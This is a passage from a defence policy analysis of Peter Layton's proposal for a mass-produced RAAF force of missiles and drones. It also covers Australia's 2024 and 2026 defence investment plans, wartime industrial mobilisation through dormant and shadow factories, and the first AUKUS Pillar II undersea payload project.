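The RAAF cannot work out what to buy from either ratio, because combat power has no agreed unit. Measured by number of machines, Australia could reach 20-40-40 by keeping every F-35 and buying enough cheap drones, but measured by spending, it would have to cut its crewed fleet severely. Layton leaves the balance to "analysis and judgment". The RAAF's Triton surveillance drones and its small order of Ghost Bats would fill only a fraction of the 40 per cent for drones, and he thinks both are too complicated to replace quickly. He would rather have simpler missiles and drones, made largely from local materials, even if they were less capable and failed more often.

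Distance is a serious problem for this part of the proposal. The most popular question at the conference was whether Australia should buy long-range missiles instead of copying Ukraine's masses of drones. Layton answered that Australian forces often fight overseas with allies, where they would face such drones. He estimated that Shaheds launched from Russia, North Korea or China could reach all of north-east Asia and most of south-east Asia. He accepted that Australia would need a different mix to defend itself alone, but did not say which.

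More than nine-tenths of the drones in Layton's monthly Russian total are FPV drones for the front line, which would be of little use against ships hundreds of kilometres from Darwin. Australia would need something closer to the Shahed or a cheap cruise missile. It could still have thousands of those, but it should not base its plans on the figure of 170,000 FPV drones.

The other difficulty is that air forces have peacetime tasks that missiles cannot do, such as intercepting unidentified aircraft, exercising with allies and delivering aid after disasters. Layton accepts that these tasks would change the balance between crewed aircraft, missiles and drones in peacetime. In his 2024 article he proposed that cargo drones link remote Pacific islands, which would cover some relief work. But each crewed aircraft the RAAF keeps for peacetime leaves less money for the cheap weapons it would need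 on the first day of a war.

### An octopus and a checklist

Layton bases his idea of how to command such a force on the octopus. He says a third of an octopus's brain power is central and gives broad direction, while the other two-thirds is spread among its eight arms. Each arm can act alone, and a lost arm grows back. He sees something similar in India's brief war with Pakistan. After unexplained losses on the first day, India held back its crewed aircraft and relied on missiles and drones, then brought the aircraft back once it had dealt with the problem.

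The comparison explains why no part of the force should depend on one headquarters, which an enemy would attack early. It leaves open who decides when two arms want the same target or airspace. In his 2025 article Layton gives that job to commanders helped by AI. He prefers an "adaptive staff", in which AI agents follow the battle and adjust plans while human officers add context and feedback. He also accepts a networked staff of the kind he associates with Delta, Ukraine's battle-management software, which has worked in combat. His preferred system is less tested. It would also face the deception he has warned about since 2018, which the Russian decoys show an enemy can produce cheaply.

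Even so, his case rests mainly on cheap production. His attrition calculation doesn't include AI, and people fly most of the FPV drones in his totals. AI matters more for coordinating hundreds of different weapons at once. It could also reduce the need for pilots, whom Layton describes as scarce in Ukraine even though courses there take only about 36 days. If AI performed worse than expected, Australia could still build a larger and more replaceable force, but would struggle to use all of it together.

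To show what would have to change, Layton works through the Fundamental Inputs to Capability, the ADF's checklist of what a military capability needs, such as people, equipment, training, facilities and industry. His main proposals and warnings are these:

- **Organisation:** Units would have to change as weapons came and went. Ukraine and Russia have each set up a separate force for uncrewed systems, but Layton does not say whether Australia should.
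- **People:** Missile and drone units could be small in peacetime and fill up with reservists in a war. They would need more technicians than operators.
- **Facilities and support:** Many missiles and drones can wait in hardened warehouses and operate from scattered sites. Some are much less mobile. The US needed 73 flights by C-17 transport aircraft to move one Patriot air defence battalion from the Pacific to the Middle East, and the RAAF has eight C-17s.
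- **Data:** The AI would need one consistent set of data, and skilled people would have to clean much of it by hand.
- **Industry:** Factories would have to be ready to make new designs before the war began.

Layton is right to worry most about training. The RAAF could fire its missiles only rarely and on controlled ranges, so it would rely on simulations to learn whether the aircraft, missiles and drones worked together or interfered with each other. Layton admits that the first full test might come in a war and that the result might be valid only briefly. He acknowledged this risk of an untried force in 2022, and his proposal reduces it only as far as the simulations are realistic.

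People may be harder to find than Layton suggests. The RAAF was already about 700 people short in 2024, by his own figures, and wanted 2,100 more by mid-2028. Reservists would cost less than full-time staff, but the RAAF would still have to recruit them.

### What the government is buying

The RAAF published the transcript of Layton's talk, and the Australian Department of Defence (2026) quoted him in its report of the conference alongside the Chief of Air Force, who called for change in general terms. This does not commit the RAAF to Layton's model.

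The government's spending plans are a better test. The table compares the ten-year totals in the Australian Department of Defence's *2024 Integrated Investment Program* (2024) and *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026). The 2024 drone figure comes from the department's *Albanese Government invests over $100 million to deliver next generation drones* (2024).

| Category | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
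|---|---|---|
| Whole program | A$330bn | A$425bn |
| Undersea warfare | A$63–76bn | A$94–130bn |
| Expeditionary air operations | A$28–33bn | A$34–41bn |
| Targeting and long-range strike | A$28–35bn | A$28–35bn |
| Guided weapons and explosives | A$16–21bn | A$26–36bn |
| Missile defence | A$14–18bn | A$21–30bn |
| Uncrewed and autonomous systems (2026 money also counted in other rows) | over A$10bn | A$12–15bn |

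Richard Marles, the defence minister, called the extra A$2–5 billion for autonomous systems "a very big step up" in the Australian Department of Defence's *Radio Interview, ABC AM* (2026), but uncrewed systems still take about 3 per cent of the program, as they did in 2024. The air force's part has grown more, from at least A$4.3 billion to as much as A$8.1 billion, though the comparison is inexact because the first figure is a minimum and the second a maximum. Up to a further A$7 billion will go to defences against drones, including a portable laser and an interceptor drone, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government to invest up to $7 billion in counter drone defence* (2026).

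Layton's model also includes missiles, and the government has moved further towards his position on these. Its plans for guided weapons and missile defence have both grown faster than the program as a whole.

The RAAF still gives priority to crewed aircraft. The Australian Department of Defence's *Plan to power up the air domain* (2024) sets out A$10–12 billion for upgrades to combat aircraft, A$5–7 billion for the weapons they launch and over A$4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. That is roughly a 50-30-20 split of new money, and it leaves out the value of the existing fleet. The department's *The next decade of investment* (2026) lists 20 new Hercules transports, longer-range missiles for existing aircraft and more Ghost Bats to make the crewed fleet deadlier and harder to destroy. Most of the other tools in the RAAF's plan exist to help crewed aircraft, which in Layton's model are one tool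 among several.

Marles has defended a mixture, saying in the Australian Department of Defence's *ASPI Defence Conference, Q&A* (2026) that no one thinks a country can rely on cheap platforms alone. Layton agrees, so the two disagree about proportions. Marles also told the ABC that Australia's distances favour larger drones, while small ones provide mass. Smaller uncrewed systems come closest to what Layton wants. According to Open Forum's *Send in the drones*, they will receive A$2.2–3.1 billion across all three services, which is less than 1 per cent of the program.

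Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is more positive than Layton about the larger drones. In The Strategist's *NDS 2026*, he welcomes Ghost Bat and the Ghost Shark submarine as a cheaper way to add mass than crewed platforms. Layton compares Ghost Bat with a Shahed instead of a fighter, so he finds it expensive and slow to build. Davis's comparison is right for an air force that wants more aircraft to win the first weeks of a war, but Layton's matters more if the war continues after those aircraft are gone.

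In 2024, Layton complained that official strategy neglected air power in favour of mainly the navy but also the army. He warned that the RAAF would need to replace major aircraft from the late 2030s, just as nuclear submarines began to take up about a tenth of the defence budget. The 2026 funding figures support his complaint. Expeditionary air operations still take about 9 per cent of the program, while the range for undersea warfare has risen by A$31–54 billion. The Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) similarly describes the new strategy as largely a continuation of the old one, with more for uncrewed systems, missile defence and long-range weapons.

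The government has moved in Layton's direction on two other points, though nothing shows that he caused it. In 2024 he asked for medium-range missiles to defend air bases, and the 2026 program includes a new medium-range air defence system. He also complained that defence plans ignored long wars and mobilisation. The 2026 strategy gives more weight to self-reliance, civil preparedness and a resilient defence industry, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy 2026 Integrated Investment Program*. The RAAF says better northern bases will help it sustain protracted combat. These would keep aircraft flying for longer but would not replace any that were lost.

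## Producing drones and missiles at home or with AUKUS partners

An air force that expects heavy losses needs factories to replace what it loses, and Layton has doubted since 2022 that Australian industry is ready. In *Evolution not Revolution*, he found that small and medium-sized firms made up about 90 per cent of the country's defence industry. They had inventive ideas for AI but little money to grow, partly because Australia has few related industries, such as personal electronics, to attract investors. American companies were buying some of these firms and forming partnerships with others.

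The government had recently made AI a Sovereign Industrial Capability Priority, which meant that Australia "must have" access to, or control over, the necessary skills, technology and intellectual property. Access is worth much less than control in a war, because a foreign supplier may have to serve its own government first. Layton thought that small firms lacked the scale for major equipment projects and that civilian employers would compete for the same AI workers. He warned that Defence could end up buying its AI abroad and relying on foreign support for the long term.

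Joint development with the United States might not change this. Austal, an Australian shipbuilder with a large American business, was fitting autonomous technology to a retired Australian patrol boat and to a much larger US Navy transport. Layton expected the Australian navy to adopt the American version because of economies of scale. He thought the Ghost Bat aircraft was the likely exception, because the two countries together might buy and support enough of the technology to sustain the Australian companies involved. But he found no other program like it, and Australia would need American approval to export the aircraft.

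Layton also described a tension over interoperability, the ability of different forces to work together and share data. A system that works well with one part of the US military may not work well with the rest of the ADF. AI adds to the problem because it needs large amounts of compatible data. If each Australian service buys whatever its American counterpart uses, the three services may find it harder to fight together.

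Australia now exports maritime drones as well as importing them. The Melbourne firm C2 Robotics had delivered its first Speartooth undersea drones to the US Navy by October 2026 and has also sold maritime drones to Germany, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drones give Australia a stronger hand in AUKUS*. Japan's navy will test the Bluebottle in 2027. Layton's forecast was about defence AI in general, so these sales don't disprove it, but they show that small Australian firms can find foreign buyers without waiting for a giant partner.

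### Innovation and manufacturing on demand

At the RAAF's 2026 conference, an audience member asked how Australia could sustain its air power through a long war while it depended on foreign suppliers. Layton replied that modern combat aircraft are poorly suited to such a war because their designers rely on layers of subcontractors, and every part and line of software has to be exactly right. To replace a lost aircraft, Australia would also need an ally willing to put Australian orders ahead of its own. Drones and simple missiles can use parts that plug together, as hobby drones do, so they should be easier to keep in service during a war.

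Layton then separates innovation from manufacturing. Companies will not keep good ideas in reserve or build spare factories unless someone pays them, so he wants the government to fund laboratories that work on new designs continuously, run by either public servants or contractors. The government would keep the intellectual property so it could give a design to whichever manufacturer was ready. He calls this "innovation on demand". For manufacturing on demand, the government would build factories in peacetime and leave them dormant.

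He set out the factories in more detail in *Preparing Australia's Defence Industrial Base for Major Conflict* (2025), an article for The Forge, a Department of Defence website. He borrowed several arrangements from the years before the Second World War:

- **Armament annexes**, an Australian idea, are dormant extensions near working government factories.
- **Shadow factories**, a British idea, belong to the government, but a contractor runs them to make another company's product.
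- **Agency factories**, also British, are government-owned plants that a company runs as an extension of its own business.

How much of this Australia needs depends on whether it fights alone and how heavily it loses. Layton sorts the possibilities into four scenarios.

| Scenario | Aim | Industrial preparation |
|---|---|---|
| With allies, light losses | Rebuild the original force | Weapons factories large enough to supply allies too |
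| With allies, heavy losses | Preserve the units most useful after the war | Extra repair plants that can manage for up to two years without foreign support |
| Alone, light losses | Keep fighting for about a year | Weapons factories with dormant annexes, and warehouses of spare parts |
| Alone, heavy losses | Change the force while fighting | All of the factory types above, plus laboratories for new designs |

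Only the last scenario calls for the full plan, and Layton describes it as a possible worst case. His air force proposal is based on a long war with heavy losses, which Australia could also fight beside allies. But his scenario for heavy losses with allies assumes that the coalition tries to win quickly, so a government using the table would have to decide for itself how much to build for a long coalition war.

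Factories also need orders. According to the summary of Layton's talk in *Australia's Road to War*, a recorded seminar (Layton 2026), 243 shadow factories and an earlier policy of self-containment made Australia self-sufficient in munitions by 1943. But the industrialist Essington Lewis had to bypass military bureaucracies that refused to place orders even after France fell in 1940, according to the same summary.

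In *Jump-Starting a Wartime National Industrial Mobilisation* (2026), also for The Forge, Layton's remedy is to prepare the first orders before a war. A committee of military buyers and civilian officials would then schedule production so that projects did not compete for the same resources. He also proposes recruiting business managers years in advance, since Lewis had spent about two decades learning about mobilisation before taking charge of munitions.

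Orders prepared in advance suit drones poorly, because drones change every few months. Layton accepts that the first orders will be inaccurate, and he would base them on broad assumptions about the size of the force and its losses. If planners cannot make even those assumptions, he would order as much as industry can make of whatever might be useful. This could repeat a mistake he found in the American mobilisation, where massive over-ordering slowed deliveries. It would be safer to reserve factory time and common parts first, and choose the exact drone later.

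### Five or six years

Layton studied how Australia, Britain and the United States mobilised for the Second World War. Each took about three years to decide what to build, find the money and a site, and design the factory. Building it and reaching mass production took another two to three years. He thinks the process would still take five or six years, so a decision made in 2026 would lead to mass production in 2031 or 2032.

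His modern example is a plant in Newcastle, New South Wales, that will make the Naval Strike Missile, an anti-ship weapon. He says it is taking about as long as the factories of the 1930s did. The plant will make at most 100 missiles a year, so he suggests that a country expecting to fire more might need two or three dormant copies of it, with workers from the original plant training the new staff.

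Even those copies would not match a great power's rate of missile production. One plant at full capacity would make about eight missiles a month and three would make 25, while Layton estimated that Russia was making 60 cruise missiles a month in mid-2025. But the Newcastle plant could build 500 missiles in five years if it ran at full capacity in peacetime. Because the missiles can be stored reasonably well, buying a larger stock now may be better than paying for an empty factory.

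The five-to-six-year estimate fits missiles much better than small drones. Ukraine began using cheap consumer drones in large numbers in mid-2022, and less than three years later, in early 2025, some 150 companies there could make about 5 million first-person-view drones a year. Ukraine was fighting for survival and could import parts, so Australia should not expect to match it in peacetime. But about half of Layton's timetable is for decisions, funding and design, and a government could choose to shorten that part. Long-range drones would probably take longer than small drones but less time than missiles.

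An article on mobilisation in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, supports Layton's general warning. It concludes that Australia could not have shortened the key steps it took between 1939 and 1942. But Layton uses the same history, so the article adds little evidence about whether modern drone workshops need as long.

One alternative is to wait for a war and then turn to commercial industry. Layton says this might work if Australia had another two-year grace period like the one between September 1939 and late 1941, but he suggests that would take luck. He adds that industry needs at least some skilled people who can train others.

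### Keeping an idle factory up to date

The hardest part of Layton's plan is keeping it current. He would store designs and production capacity instead of finished drones, which partly avoids the problem of stock going out of date. But tools and software also date, and Layton calls fast design change "a significant problem" for his network of factories. He expects design changes to be easier for small, light products, which factories could make with 3D printing and other flexible methods.

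Designers in his laboratories would also lack the wartime pressure that Ukraine's designers face, and in peacetime they would have to guess what an enemy might do. Exercises against skilled jamming teams and close work with Ukraine would help, but the first months of a war would still expose mistakes. The laboratories would be most useful if they could correct those mistakes quickly.

Idle factories can lose their workforce, and Layton admits that keeping several on standby would be complicated and expensive. He gives no estimate of the cost, so it is hard to say whether Australia should build dormant plants, buy more weapons now or pay existing firms to keep spare capacity. For drones, paying existing firms looks promising because Ocius and C2 Robotics can use export orders to keep trained people working on current designs.

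Local assembly would still leave Australia dependent on other countries. Layton thinks it "probably unlikely" that Australia could make every part, and he notes that Russia depends heavily on China. The Ukrainians believe their drone supply chain no longer depends heavily on China. Australia could stockpile imported motors and chips, which should become outdated more slowly than complete drones, and choose designs that accept parts from several suppliers. Layton concludes in The Forge that no country can mobilise entirely by itself.

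Australia's allies may have few weapons to spare. In 1973 the United States took missiles from its stocks in Europe to supply Israel, and Layton says replacing them took seven or eight years. He expects the stocks used in recent wars to recover only in the middle of the next decade. This is a strong argument for making some weapons in Australia even if it costs more, because allies may be unable to deliver any during a war.

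### What Layton has said about AUKUS

Layton gave his fullest view of AUKUS in *Helping AUKUS Last the Distance*, a RUSI commentary he wrote after the three governments announced their submarine plan in March 2023. He called it "a vast, high-risk plan" that would need public support for decades. The estimated cost was A$270–370 billion, and the ADF had to find A$3 billion in savings to help pay for the first four years. He wanted the government to engage with critics, explain the plan properly and appoint a dedicated minister who would report regularly to parliament.

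The commentary is mainly about Pillar I, the submarines. Layton reported a worry that autonomous vehicles would reduce the value of large submarines by the 2040s. He added that the three navies' experiments would put capable autonomous vessels into service well before Australia received its first submarine in 2033. The Bluebottle has already confirmed that forecast, although it is a slow surveillance boat and cannot do a submarine's job. Layton did not argue that Australia should cancel the submarines and buy drones.

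Layton has said much less about Pillar II. In a short paragraph in the 2022 study, he described the pillar's early AI research without assessing it. The research aimed to make decisions faster and more accurate, defend against AI-enabled threats and keep autonomous systems working in contested environments.

At the 2026 conference, an official from the AUKUS advanced capabilities office asked Layton what role expensive hypersonic weapons, one of Pillar II's subjects, had in a war of cheap, plentiful missiles. Layton called them a niche weapon that is very hard to defend against and could be valuable on the first day of a war, for instance against warships in port. He hoped they would become simpler and cheaper. He does not appear to have published a judgement of Pillar II as a program.

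### Pillar II's first joint project

Dean and Nason (2025), writing for the United States Studies Centre in *AUKUS Pillar II Is Failing in Its Mission*, called the program "a solution in search of a problem". They argued that the three governments had taken on too many technologies at once, and had picked them before deciding which military problems to solve. Pillar II had produced some results, including an algorithm that helps the three countries' patrol aircraft share information about submarines, but it had little dedicated money. Dean and Nason wanted a shared fund and one to three flagship programs close to entering service.

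According to The Strategist's *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast*, companies complained that governments had buried the funding in existing budget lines, so firms could not tell when or how to invest. Each country also assessed and paid for projects through its own system, so joint work moved on three separate schedules. The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn't focused, it may become just a pile of good intentions* added that narrowing the program could shut out useful partners such as Japan and South Korea.

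On 30 May 2026 the partners announced their first "signature project", to develop payloads, such as sensors and weapons, and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles. Deliveries are planned from 2027. Each country will first develop payloads that fit the others' vehicles, and the three will then develop and produce some together, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026). The fact sheet covers shared standards and common control systems but does not mention AI.

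The project addresses several of the criticisms. It is a single flagship project with a delivery date, and Defence Minister Marles said the three countries were investing "real money" (Australian Department of Defence, *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore*, 2026). The department also ties the project to "near-term warfighting objectives" (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

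Those objectives are still very broad. The joint statement, in the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore*, includes surveillance, strike, logistics, electronic warfare, protecting seabed infrastructure, hunting submarines and clearing mines. This list covers most of what a navy does underwater, so it does not show which problem the partners would solve first.

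Britain will now lead work on three payloads for all three fleets, according to Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026). One is a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image. The others are a sensor for finding submarines and a device that acts on a target without striking it. The announcement followed a week of trials in San Diego, where Britain's contribution included 13 uncrewed surface vessels and four underwater gliders. The payloads suggest a clearer military need than the joint statement did, mostly for finding things underwater.

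Layton has not assessed the project against his criteria of low cost, large numbers and local production. The fact sheet gives no unit price or quantity, so there is not yet enough information to judge cost or numbers. The interchangeable payloads resemble the plug-together products he favours. If one sensor fits three countries' vehicles, manufacturers can make more of each type and Australia can replace a vehicle without replacing everything inside it. The Bluebottle meets his criteria more clearly because it is cheap, Australian-made and on order in quantity.

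Common standards would also help Australian forces work with their allies, though Defence would still have to connect the same vehicles to the rest of the ADF. ASPI's *Undersea power* (2026) proposes a wider test of whether AUKUS develops the people, industry and infrastructure Australia needs before the submarines arrive. The analysts John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen want the government to publish a capability report so that parliament can judge this, much as Layton wanted a minister to answer to parliament for the submarines.

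The signature project fits Layton's advice least well on local production. British firms will develop the three payloads, so in a long war Australia could be waiting for replacements from the other side of the world while Britain needed them too. Australia could reduce that risk by negotiating the right to make the payloads itself and preparing a factory before it needs one. The partners have promised joint production later, but the fact sheet gives no location.
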